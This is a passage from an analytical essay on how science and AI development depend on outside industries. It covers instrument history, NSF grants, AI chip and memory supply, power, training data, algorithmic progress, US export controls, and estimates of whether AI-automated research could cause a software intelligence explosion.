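The two would conflict if the decisive parts in the 111 innovations came mostly from scientists' own workshops, because the import claim would then be wrong for these instruments. Jena glass is a case of this kind, and so is the scientific CCD if Janesick is right about it. To find out, somebody would need to trace the parts as well as the inventors, establishing which component made each innovation possible, who developed it and when it went on sale.

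The delay between a part's arrival and its use would also help show what limits progress. Flint glass had been on sale for some 70 years before anyone made an achromatic lens with it, so the missing input was an idea. Astronomers put a CCD on a telescope within six years of its invention, which suggests that they had been waiting for a better detector. If most delays were long, scientists' ideas would be the main limit on progress, even in instruments with many parts from outside industries.

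The pattern also holds outside science. According to BBVA OpenMind's *innovation by users*, the companies that used the equipment developed most of the major innovations in semiconductor processing and nearly all the most important ones in oil refining. Von Hippel's result therefore separates users of equipment from sellers, and a chipmaker that builds its own furnace counts as a user, just as a chemist who builds a spectrometer does.

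### What small grants can take credit for

Astronomers also develop technology on purpose, with public money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF)'s Advanced Technologies and Instrumentation programme funds ideas that are too risky for larger budgets. Kurczynski and Neff (2018) reviewed the programme's first thirty years in *Advanced Technologies and Instrumentation and the National Science Foundation*, and Kurczynski and Milojević later extended the review. Both reviews attribute large results to small early grants.

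Their best example is a way of making mirrors. Roger Angel of the University of Arizona began with a home-made kiln in his backyard and went on to melt glass in a rotating furnace. The surface of a spinning liquid settles into a parabola, which is the shape that focuses starlight to a point. Its focal length depends only on gravity, $g$, and the speed of rotation, $\omega$:

$$f=\frac{g}{2\omega^2}$$

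For a focal length of 9.6 metres, the furnace has to turn just under seven times a minute. If the glass set flat instead, an optician making a mirror 8.4 metres across would have to grind out a hollow 46 centimetres deep, removing about 28 tonnes of glass.

The NSF gave Angel's laboratory $5 million in early support. The laboratory made the single mirror that replaced the six military ones in the Multiple Mirror Telescope, and it is now making mirrors for the Giant Magellan Telescope. The mirrors are made of borosilicate glass, a type that industry developed, but an astronomer invented the method of making them.

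Another grant, in 2002, paid for a comparison of CCD and CMOS sensors for what became the Rubin Observatory's camera. Kurczynski and Milojević write that without this money, the camera's array of detectors "may not have ever been developed".

Testing such claims would require knowing what happened to similar projects that did not get a grant. The reviews instead compare the programme with Planetary Astronomy, another NSF programme, which funds science without an emphasis on instruments. Researchers acknowledged 44 percent of the 496 instrument grants in at least one journal article, compared with 31 percent of the 445 planetary grants. The articles from both programmes had about the same citation impact.

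This shows that people who build instruments publish as successfully as other astronomers. But the instrument programme spent $222 million, 2.3 times as much as the planetary programme. Per million dollars, it produced about 1.0 acknowledged grants, compared with about 1.4 for the planetary programme. More importantly, everyone in the comparison had received money. Articles from both programmes were cited more often than astronomy papers in general, but Kurczynski and Milojević put this down to the NSF having chosen the best proposals. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would be much more informative.

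Publications are also a poor measure of an instrument's value. Kurczynski and Neff list a grant to Anthony Tyson, who also held the 2002 camera grant, among the influential ones, although their search found only one article that acknowledged it, and that article had no citations.

Kurczynski and Neff both worked at the NSF, and their case histories mostly start from successes. They include one partial failure, that of Edward Kibblewhite, who received four grants between 1993 and 2008 to develop lasers that create artificial stars. Several large telescopes used lasers of his type in their early work, but current systems use a different design.

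The claim for Angel's mirrors seems more believable than the claim for the Rubin camera. Few other customers wanted glass discs that large, though the Air Force and private donors also paid for the laboratory. American astronomers ranked the Rubin observatory as their top priority among ground-based projects in 2010, so somebody would probably have paid to compare two kinds of sensor for its camera.

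The programme also paid for technology that came from industry. A third of its 67 smallest grants, those under $50,000, were for equipment, and in the 1980s and 1990s it supplied many observatories with CCD cameras. Other grants paid for a laboratory in Arizona to thin and coat commercial chips so that they recorded more light.

### From the physics laboratory to the chip factory

Industry also adopts instruments that scientists invent. In *Scientific Instrumentation and University Research* (1992), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that people who looked for the practical benefits of university science had paid too little attention to its instruments. Researchers build an instrument to answer a question, and manufacturers sometimes later use it for something unrelated.

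Ion implantation is one of the clearest examples of industry adopting a machine that scientists developed for their own research. To make a transistor, a chipmaker has to add a small, exact number of foreign atoms to the silicon. Nuclear physicists had spent decades building machines that strip electrons from atoms, accelerate the resulting ions with high voltage and steer them with magnets. Chip factories use the same kind of machine to shoot ions into a wafer. The voltage sets how deep the ions go, and because each ion carries a known charge, engineers can count them by measuring the electric current.

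Suppose a wafer 30 centimetres across needs 10 trillion ions on every square centimetre. Its area is 707 square centimetres, and each ion carries $1.6\times10^{-19}$ coulombs, so the total charge is

$$707\times10^{13}\times1.6\times10^{-19}\approx 0.0011\ \text{coulombs}$$

A beam of 100 microamperes delivers this in about 11 seconds. The older method, in which atoms soaked into hot silicon from a gas, gave much less control. Kemmer made his silicon detectors for particle physics with a chip-making process that included ion implantation, so part of the technology physicists took from industry had originally come from physicists.

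Chipmakers depend even more obviously on electron microscopes. The lines on an advanced chip are far too narrow for a light microscope to resolve. Factories usually use the *scanning* electron microscope, which sweeps a fine beam across the surface and counts the electrons knocked loose at each point. Engineers in Germany and at RCA had built early versions, but Charles Oatley and his students at Cambridge University developed the practical one from 1948. The Cambridge Instrument Company began selling it in 1965. In the 1980s Hitachi and others adapted it to measure the width of circuit lines on wafers during production.

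Microscopes have to improve along with chips. Suppose a factory must keep the width of its lines within 10 percent, and its engineers follow the common rule that a measurement should be ten times as precise as the tolerance it checks. They then have to measure a line 1,000 nanometres wide to within 10 nanometres, and a line 20 nanometres wide to within 0.2 nanometres, about the size of an atom. Chipmaking and electron microscopy are therefore complements, because a factory gains little from printing finer lines if it cannot measure them.

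Oatley's students also took the technology beyond measurement. One of them, Alec Broers, used electron beams at IBM to draw extremely fine patterns. Chipmakers now draw the master patterns for their circuits with electron beams and copy them onto wafers with light.

Scientists also invented most of the new capabilities of Auger and ESCA instruments, but within a few decades the makers' sales rose and fell with chipmakers' business. Instrument Business Outlook's *Electron Spectroscopy for Chemical Analysis* lists semiconductors ahead of universities among the largest markets for ESCA, and its *Auger Electron Spectroscopy* attributes a fall in Auger sales in 2008 mainly to weak demand from the chip industry.

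These markets are tiny. Companies sold about $54 million worth of ESCA systems in 2009, when chip sales were more than 4,000 times as large. But chipmakers can depend on these instruments without spending much on them. A chipmaker needs only a few to find out why a film a few atoms thick won't stick, and a failed production line costs far more than an instrument.

It is often unclear whether such an instrument belongs to science or industry. The sociologists Bernward Joerges and Terry Shinn, who edited *Instrumentation Between Science, State and Industry* (2001), use the term "research-technology" for general-purpose devices whose makers work between universities, companies and government. One of their main examples is the physicist Jesse Beams, who spent much of his career at the University of Virginia building machines that spin objects very fast. Biologists used his centrifuges to separate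 large molecules, and the wartime atomic project tried them on uranium. The centrifuges are hard to classify in a count that must label each device "science" or "industry".

People in this position have to satisfy two sets of customs, because scientists expect one another to share what they know, whereas a company has to sell it. *Scientific Instrument Making, Epistemology, and the Conflict between Gift and Commodity Economics* examines an instrument developed by the American company Baird Associates. Getting instruments into industry also takes deliberate effort. A National Academies committee on materials research called for special attention to passing new instrument technology on to research laboratories, commercial manufacturers and eventually the industries that will use it.

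### NASA and the integrated circuit

Agencies that fund science often claim credit for its industrial results. The most popular of these claims is that NASA's orders helped create the chip industry. The computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon was one of the first large uses of integrated circuits.

The historian Andrew Butrica asked the narrower question of what NASA did in the Apollo years to improve the way companies *manufactured* integrated circuits. Dick (2015) summarises his answer as "not so simple" in *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight*, which includes Butrica's study. Manufacturing is a separate question because a customer can help an industry by buying its early, expensive products without contributing to its methods. The armed forces were also large early buyers, so even the effect of the orders is hard to credit to NASA alone.

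Butrica also examined the claim that NASA originated micro-electromechanical systems, tiny machines etched in silicon that astronomers later used as deformable mirrors. He found that the work was a close collaboration with Stanford University. Dick notes that NASA seldom examines its claims about spin-offs very closely, and his scepticism is more persuasive because he was the agency's chief historian.

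### Does the wider loop close?

Quantum physics explained why silicon conducts as it does, and physicists at a telephone company used that knowledge to invent the transistor. Chips then improved the detectors and computers used in every science. Science and industry together may therefore form a feedback loop, in which discoveries lead to better instruments, even though astronomy does not form one by itself.

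The loop can keep itself accelerating, though, only if the influence is strong in both directions, as the two-sector calculation showed. Stories about accelerators and microscopes prove that a return influence exists, but not how large it is.

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations linking 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They found that 61 percent of the patents led back to a research article, typically through a chain of two to four citations. Of the articles cited at least once, 80 percent led forward to a patent. Science and invention are clearly connected, but in a dense network a chain of four citations can link work that has little in common. The links also run only from science to patents, so they leave out what science takes from invention, and a citation does not show how much slower the invention would have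 been without the article.

Only one study here measures both directions, and it covers a much earlier period. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that modern growth began when theoretical and practical knowledge started to reinforce each other in the eighteenth century. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2026) tests this on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Book titles at the time averaged 55 words, long enough to serve as summaries.

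Koschnick used a language model, fine-tuned on texts of the period, to calculate how similar titles were in meaning. A title counts as innovative if it resembles later works in its field more than earlier ones. Theory here means physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias, and practical knowledge means technical books, navigation, scientific instruments and patents. A practical work counts as drawing on theory if it is closer to recent theoretical works than similar, earlier practical works were. The same test applies to theoretical works that drew on practical knowledge.

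Before 1720, practical works that drew more on theory were less innovative than others in the same field and year. Some of the theory was wrong. Many people believed, for example, that a suction pump could raise water to any height, but suction pumps fail above about 10 metres. Poor instruments misled theorists too. Early telescopes showed stars as small discs, which were an optical artefact. If the Earth went round the Sun, stars that looked this big would have to be impossibly large, so opponents of that idea used the discs as evidence against it.

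By the middle of the eighteenth century, the relationship between theory and practice had become positive in both directions. Between 1760 and 1779, practical works that drew twice as much on theory were 10.6 percent more innovative, and theoretical works that drew twice as much on practice were 8.3 percent more innovative. Among the practical fields, navigation and scientific instruments influenced theory the most.

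To rule out a mere change in writing style, Koschnick repeated the calculation with 44 other subjects, from poetry to law. None had as large a positive effect in 1760–1779. Rewriting all the titles in a plain style also left the main results unchanged.

However, the innovation score is only weakly related to other signs of success. Its raw correlation with later citations is 0.02 for patents from 1720 to 1799, and its correlation with the number of editions of a book is 0.07. (Modern measures of innovation also agree poorly, and the correlation between a patent's citations and its market value is only 0.11.) One estimate, for 1760–1779, loses statistical significance if the measure of what a work drew on includes patents. Koschnick describes the results as associations between titles, so they do not prove that borrowing from theory made a work more innovative.

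Even taken at face value, the effects are small. As elasticities, they are 0.146 from theory to practice and 0.114 from practice to theory. If these were the cross-elasticities in the two-sector model, and each sector had an own-elasticity of 0.5, the number that decides whether growth accelerates would be

$$0.5+\sqrt{0.146\times0.114}\approx0.63$$

This is well below the threshold of 1, which the pair would reach only if each sector had an own-elasticity of about 0.87. The calculation is only an illustration, because Koschnick measured how innovative individual works were, not the growth rate of a whole field. But it shows that a feedback loop can be "positive" in Mokyr's sense, with each side helping the other, and still be too weak to accelerate without outside help.

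There is no comparable estimate for modern instruments and the chip industry, partly because the people involved are hard to count. *Instruments of Commerce and Knowledge*, a study of microscopes that scan a surface with a fine probe, points out that surveys work well for groups backed by an institution, such as a university or a professional society. The community around an instrument has no such institution and keeps changing.

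How much scientific instruments help industry in return probably differs greatly between sciences. A better electron microscope can help a chipmaker find a fault, and better chips can go into the next microscope's camera and computer, so this loop may well be strong. A better telescope does very little for a chip factory. Astronomers benefit from the wider loop between science and industry mainly because other scientists help keep it going.

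## What AI development takes from the chip, power and data industries

AI developers buy far more from the chip industry than astronomers or microscopists do. They also need electricity to run the chips and data to train their models, and most of both comes from outside the field.

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a long chain of calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer has the network predict the next word in a passage of text, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this trillions of times. Nearly all the work is multiplying large matrices, so the developer's compute (the amount of computation available) limits how big the network can be and how much text it can learn from.

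### From game cards to AI chips

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs. The network's five best guesses left out the right answer for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best entry. Networks of this type dated from the 1980s, but two graphics cards that NVIDIA sold for playing video games let the Toronto group train one with 60 million parameters on 1.2 million pictures in less than a week.

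The graphics cards were an imported technology in the strict sense, since gamers had paid for their development. Krizhevsky wrote the code that ran his kind of network on them efficiently, and split the network across two cards because it did not fit in one card's memory. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) stated that its results could be improved simply by waiting for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. In terms of the instrument model, Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected outside technology to keep improving without any effort of theirs.

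NVIDIA began designing chips specifically for AI. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares two of them. The H100 of 2022 cost $34,000, six times as much as the P100 of 2016, but it did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Over the long run, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, which would give only about a fivefold improvement over those six years.

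Lower precision probably explains much of the difference. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. The same shift left chips with fewer of the 64-bit units that scientists use. Going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip about eight times faster, but Epoch AI sees little or no room for another halving.

### Who makes an AI chip

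IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides chipmaking into three steps: design, fabrication and packaging. NVIDIA and AMD design chips for sale, while Google and Amazon also design chips, largely for their own data centres. AI developers usually don't go beyond the design step. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of these chips, mostly in Taiwan.

To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines focus it with mirrors. The mirrors come from Zeiss, the company that used Otto Schott's glass to improve its microscopes in the 1880s.

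A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of several memory chips stacked together. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of it, and TSMC joins it to the processor in the final package. This memory first reached the market in 2015 on a graphics card for games, and it is now the most expensive part of an AI chip.

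A shortage at any step holds back the rest. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor chips. Most of those processors went into phones and other products, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers, but they had few other buyers to outbid for memory.

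TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the tightest constraint, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. By March 2026, processors were also in short supply. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported that TSMC could not meet demand for wafers from N3, one of its most advanced processes.

In October 2026 SK Hynix forecast that the memory shortage would last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company benefits if customers believe this, because worried customers sign long contracts. More than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity is already under such contracts, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Memory makers also have a reason to expand cautiously, because they could end up with too many factories (Howell, 2026,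 *Beyond the Memory Cycle*).

Even so, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it rises only 1.3-fold a year, so buyers must be spending about 1.9 times as much each year. Like the builders of the MOTHRA telescope, AI developers gain capacity mainly by buying more components, and much less from improvements in the components.

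### Electricity, and the wait for it

An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. The five largest AI chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. At 1,000 watts each, those chips would need 20 gigawatts. Many older chips draw less, but cooling and other equipment add to the total. Epoch AI puts the total capacity of AI data centres at that time in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

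The amount of computation chips do per watt doubles roughly every 2.7 years. NVIDIA's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much per watt as its A100 from 2020. Sales of computing capacity grow much faster than efficiency, so the power needed by each year's new chips is still nearly double the previous year's. If the supply of power stopped growing, owners could still add capacity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, but their capacity would double only about every 2.7 years.

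These amounts are still small for the world as a whole. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 in 2030. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place in time. The agency found that a company could build a data centre in two or three years, while a new transmission line in a rich country took four to eight. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

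Neighbours can also stop a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that companies cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

Some developers generate their own power. Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines next to its data centre in Memphis, but it had to get the turbines and the gas from other companies, so it mostly replaced one outside supplier with others. Of the three inputs, electricity is also the one most closely tied to growth, because every additional chip needs more of it.

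### Three sources of data

Language models learn first from text that people wrote for other people to read. The pictures in the ImageNet contest likewise came from the web, where people had posted them for their own reasons. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) describe data as a by-product of economic activity and a strong complement to AI. Models now train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, which is close to all the human-written text developers can get.

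This text is AI's equivalent of the surplus radar sets that radio astronomers inherited. It took an enormous amount of work to produce, and developers got most of it almost free, though publishers have since sued over its use. Training doesn't use it up, so developers can train any number of models on it. But people write new text far more slowly than developers add chips, so the supply is nearly constant.

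Developers can still select better training data from what already exists. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite a comparison in which a carefully filtered dataset reportedly let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute. Most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in the compute they required.

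The second source is work that developers pay for. Much of what a lawyer or an engineer knows never appears on the web, so data companies hire experts to write answers, grade a model's attempts and design practice tasks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that one such company, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion, and puts data costs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions. Some of the money pays for simulated workplaces. Farboodi and colleagues describe one as a virtual computer with an email inbox, a chat account and coding tools, in which a model can practise office work. This data still comes from outside, but people make it specifically for AI, so it isn't imported technology.

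Developers use AI to produce the third kind. A model can write practice problems, and for mathematics or software a program can often check the answers, so people don't have to grade them. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the stronger model's performance and took about 3 percent as much compute to train.

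Data is therefore the input that AI developers have gone furthest towards producing themselves. It is hard to say how far, because Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what companies spend on data. Some distillation also depends on outsiders, since a company that distils a competitor's model rather than its own is relying on the competitor's chips and data.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

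If most AI progress came from better algorithms, outside suppliers would matter less than you would guess from their sales. Researchers usually measure these improvements by *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying efficiency by the compute used gives "effective compute".

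Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from hundreds of published models that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Training compute rose about 10-million-fold. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to compare them in powers of ten. Algorithms contributed 4.3 and compute 7, so algorithms would account for a little under 40 percent of the progress.

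Gundlach and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together raised it by less than a factor of ten.

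They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that works through a text one word at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, and when they extended this trend to the large runs of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360 times.

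| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the gain, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes measured | 2.6 times | 12% |

The first two changes, which make up 88 percent of the total, give their full benefit only in large training runs. A developer who had adopted both but kept to the small runs of 2012 would have gained far less. Much of the decade's progress may therefore have come from a few inventions that became more valuable as developers bought more chips, rather than from steady invention.

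For this reason, progress cannot be divided cleanly between chips and methods. Suppose a new method is equivalent to having 5 times as much compute in small runs and 100 times as much in large ones, and a company switches to it while also using 10,000 times more compute. Its effective compute rises 10,000 × 100, or a million-fold. There are two correct ways to divide this gain, depending on which change comes first. If the company buys the chips and then switches methods, the method adds a factor of 100, or a third of the progress measured in powers of ten. If it switches methods first, the method adds only a factor of 5, or 12 percent, and the chips seem to account for the rest.

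Analysts can also credit algorithms with progress that nobody made. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually calculate efficiency as whatever compute fails to explain. Let $A$ stand for the quality of the algorithms and $T$ for training compute (not outside technology, as in the instrument model). The usual assumption is that capability equals $A\times T$. They contrast this with an extreme case:

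$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

Here good algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. With $A=1{,}000$ and $T=100$, capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000, and a better algorithm would not raise it. If compute doubles to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. An analyst who divides capability by compute would see efficiency double from 100 to 200, even though the algorithms had not changed.

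Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger modern models that all use the same methods. The efficiency of this series seems to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The direction of the MIT result seems believable, but not its exact size, because the largest networks were tiny, at 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. The two big changes still account for most of the gain when the team varies the measured difference in scaling by 25 percent. But Ho and colleagues had looked for the same kind of effect in their data on published models and judged it negligible. Ho has since accepted in Epoch AI's newsletter that scale plays an important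 part, but he adds that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks is easier to explain by better data.

Another objection to reading it as a law of nature is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they had large runs to test them on. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

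Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Part of the gap arises because MIRI's estimate counts all the ways a developer can catch up with an earlier model, including training after the main run, while Gundlach's excludes better data. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

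### When a government cuts the supply

Export controls are a more direct test because they take away one input and leave the others mostly in place. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers still stayed close behind American ones, which might suggest that they didn't need the chips.

Chinese companies got many advanced chips despite the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rented advanced chips in other countries, which the controls did not clearly forbid.

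A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this second route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

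The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The largest AI projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Within days Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use NVIDIA chips in Indonesia, according to The Information (*China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips in Indonesia*). Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expected this gap to grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

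One reason to expect a delay of this kind is that a training run takes twice as long on half as many chips. But the report is only a forecast from unnamed people, and a company in Moonshot's position has an interest in how governments see the rule. The forecast also doesn't show how strongly progress depends on chips. If the rate of releases is proportional to compute, Moonshot would have to lose half its compute for the rate to halve. If the elasticity is 0.5, it would have to lose three-quarters. Nobody outside the company can tell which case applies without knowing how much of its compute is abroad.

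Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had fallen behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect. It planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November. Z.AI had been importing data as well as chips, and one person who spoke to The Business Times blamed the delay partly on a smaller supply of data, because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping competitors from distilling their models. The same person expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027.

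Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and a new design, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times as large. If so, better methods can replace some of the missing compute. However, the company made this claim while advertising the model, which it had built on an existing one.

As in the helium-3 shortage, the restriction mainly affects expansion, since Moonshot can keep running the models it has.

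### The customer that steers its suppliers

When astronomers adopted the CCD, they were a small market for an industry focused on other uses. AI developers were in the same position in 2012. By the quarter that NVIDIA reported in November 2026, data-centre sales made up about 93 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

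A supplier that earns much of its revenue from one kind of customer does its research for that customer. AI developers decide what NVIDIA's standard product will be, and its chips have fast units for eight-bit and four-bit numbers because those developers wanted them. Astronomers have occasionally influenced a supplier in this way, as when German observatories ordered the mirrors that led to the glass-ceramic Zerodur, but they had to pay for a special product.

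Today's AI chips are therefore no longer borrowed from gaming, as the cards of 2012 were. They still come from outside the companies that train models, so AI self-improvement continues to depend on outsiders. Krizhevsky and his colleagues could wait for better cards because gamers would pay for their development. AI companies now have to raise the money for their chips through sales or from investors. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the industry's spending fell, NVIDIA would have much less to spend on the next generation of chips.

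The AI industry has less influence over suppliers further up the chain. It dominates the market for high-bandwidth memory, so the memory maker SK Hynix has a strong incentive to develop what AI needs. In 2025, AI chips still shared TSMC's most advanced production lines with phone chips, and phone makers took a large part of the output and helped pay for each new process. Power companies have many other customers, and even a large order for electricity can't get a transmission line built in six months.

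Other customers now have to adapt to what AI buys. Memory for phones, cars and game consoles became more expensive in 2025 because the few companies that make it also make memory for AI. *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reports that the price of graphics cards has soared too, so gamers, who paid for the chips that started deep learning, are competing with AI for memory.

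## Whether AI progress can accelerate without more outside inputs

An AI developer that could not buy more chips could still have its AI systems keep improving the software that runs on the chips it already owned. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data preparation and the way a model works through a problem. If better software alone could keep accelerating progress, chipmakers and power companies would lose most of their influence over the pace of AI.

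The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not follow, because better designers may face harder design problems, and progress can then slow even as the designers keep improving.

### The software-only argument

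In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a detailed case for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their argument starts from the point when AI can do every part of AI research, from choosing a question to testing the answer.

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the first such system could then run an enormous number of copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put a number on this. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing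 one by the other gives

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5\times10^{5}}=2\times10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. But this assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson note that the first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

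Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guess that the new workforce of AI researchers might shorten this to a month or two. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. In their example, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, and every later doubling takes more papers than the one before.

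| | Progress fades | Progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work during each doubling | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns. In the left column, the number of papers triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so the researchers fall behind. In the right column, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Some physical limit would end the process before then.

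For real research, the corresponding quantity is $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, which is the same threshold as $\phi = 1$ in the instrument model once AI does the research. Epoch AI's central estimates of $r$, which Eth and Davidson use, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning to play video games from limited data and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for progress that these figures miss, such as entirely new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the figures come from years in which researchers were also getting more chips.

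That last step matters more than any of the measurements because it shifts the range from mostly above the threshold to spanning it. Nobody has measured how large the step should be.

Even a fading loop could bring a lot of progress for a while. With $r = 0.7$ and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later simulated the whole process in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), using a median $r$ of 1.2 and a ceiling on how good software can get. They estimated about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' worth of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

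Large models also take about three months to train, which could slow each round of self-improvement. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far this would work.

### Experiments need chips

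Researchers often can't tell which AI ideas work until they try them, and experiments use compute. On a fixed stock of chips, millions of AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for results. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this the best objection to the idea that AI progress can accelerate without more chips. How serious it is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

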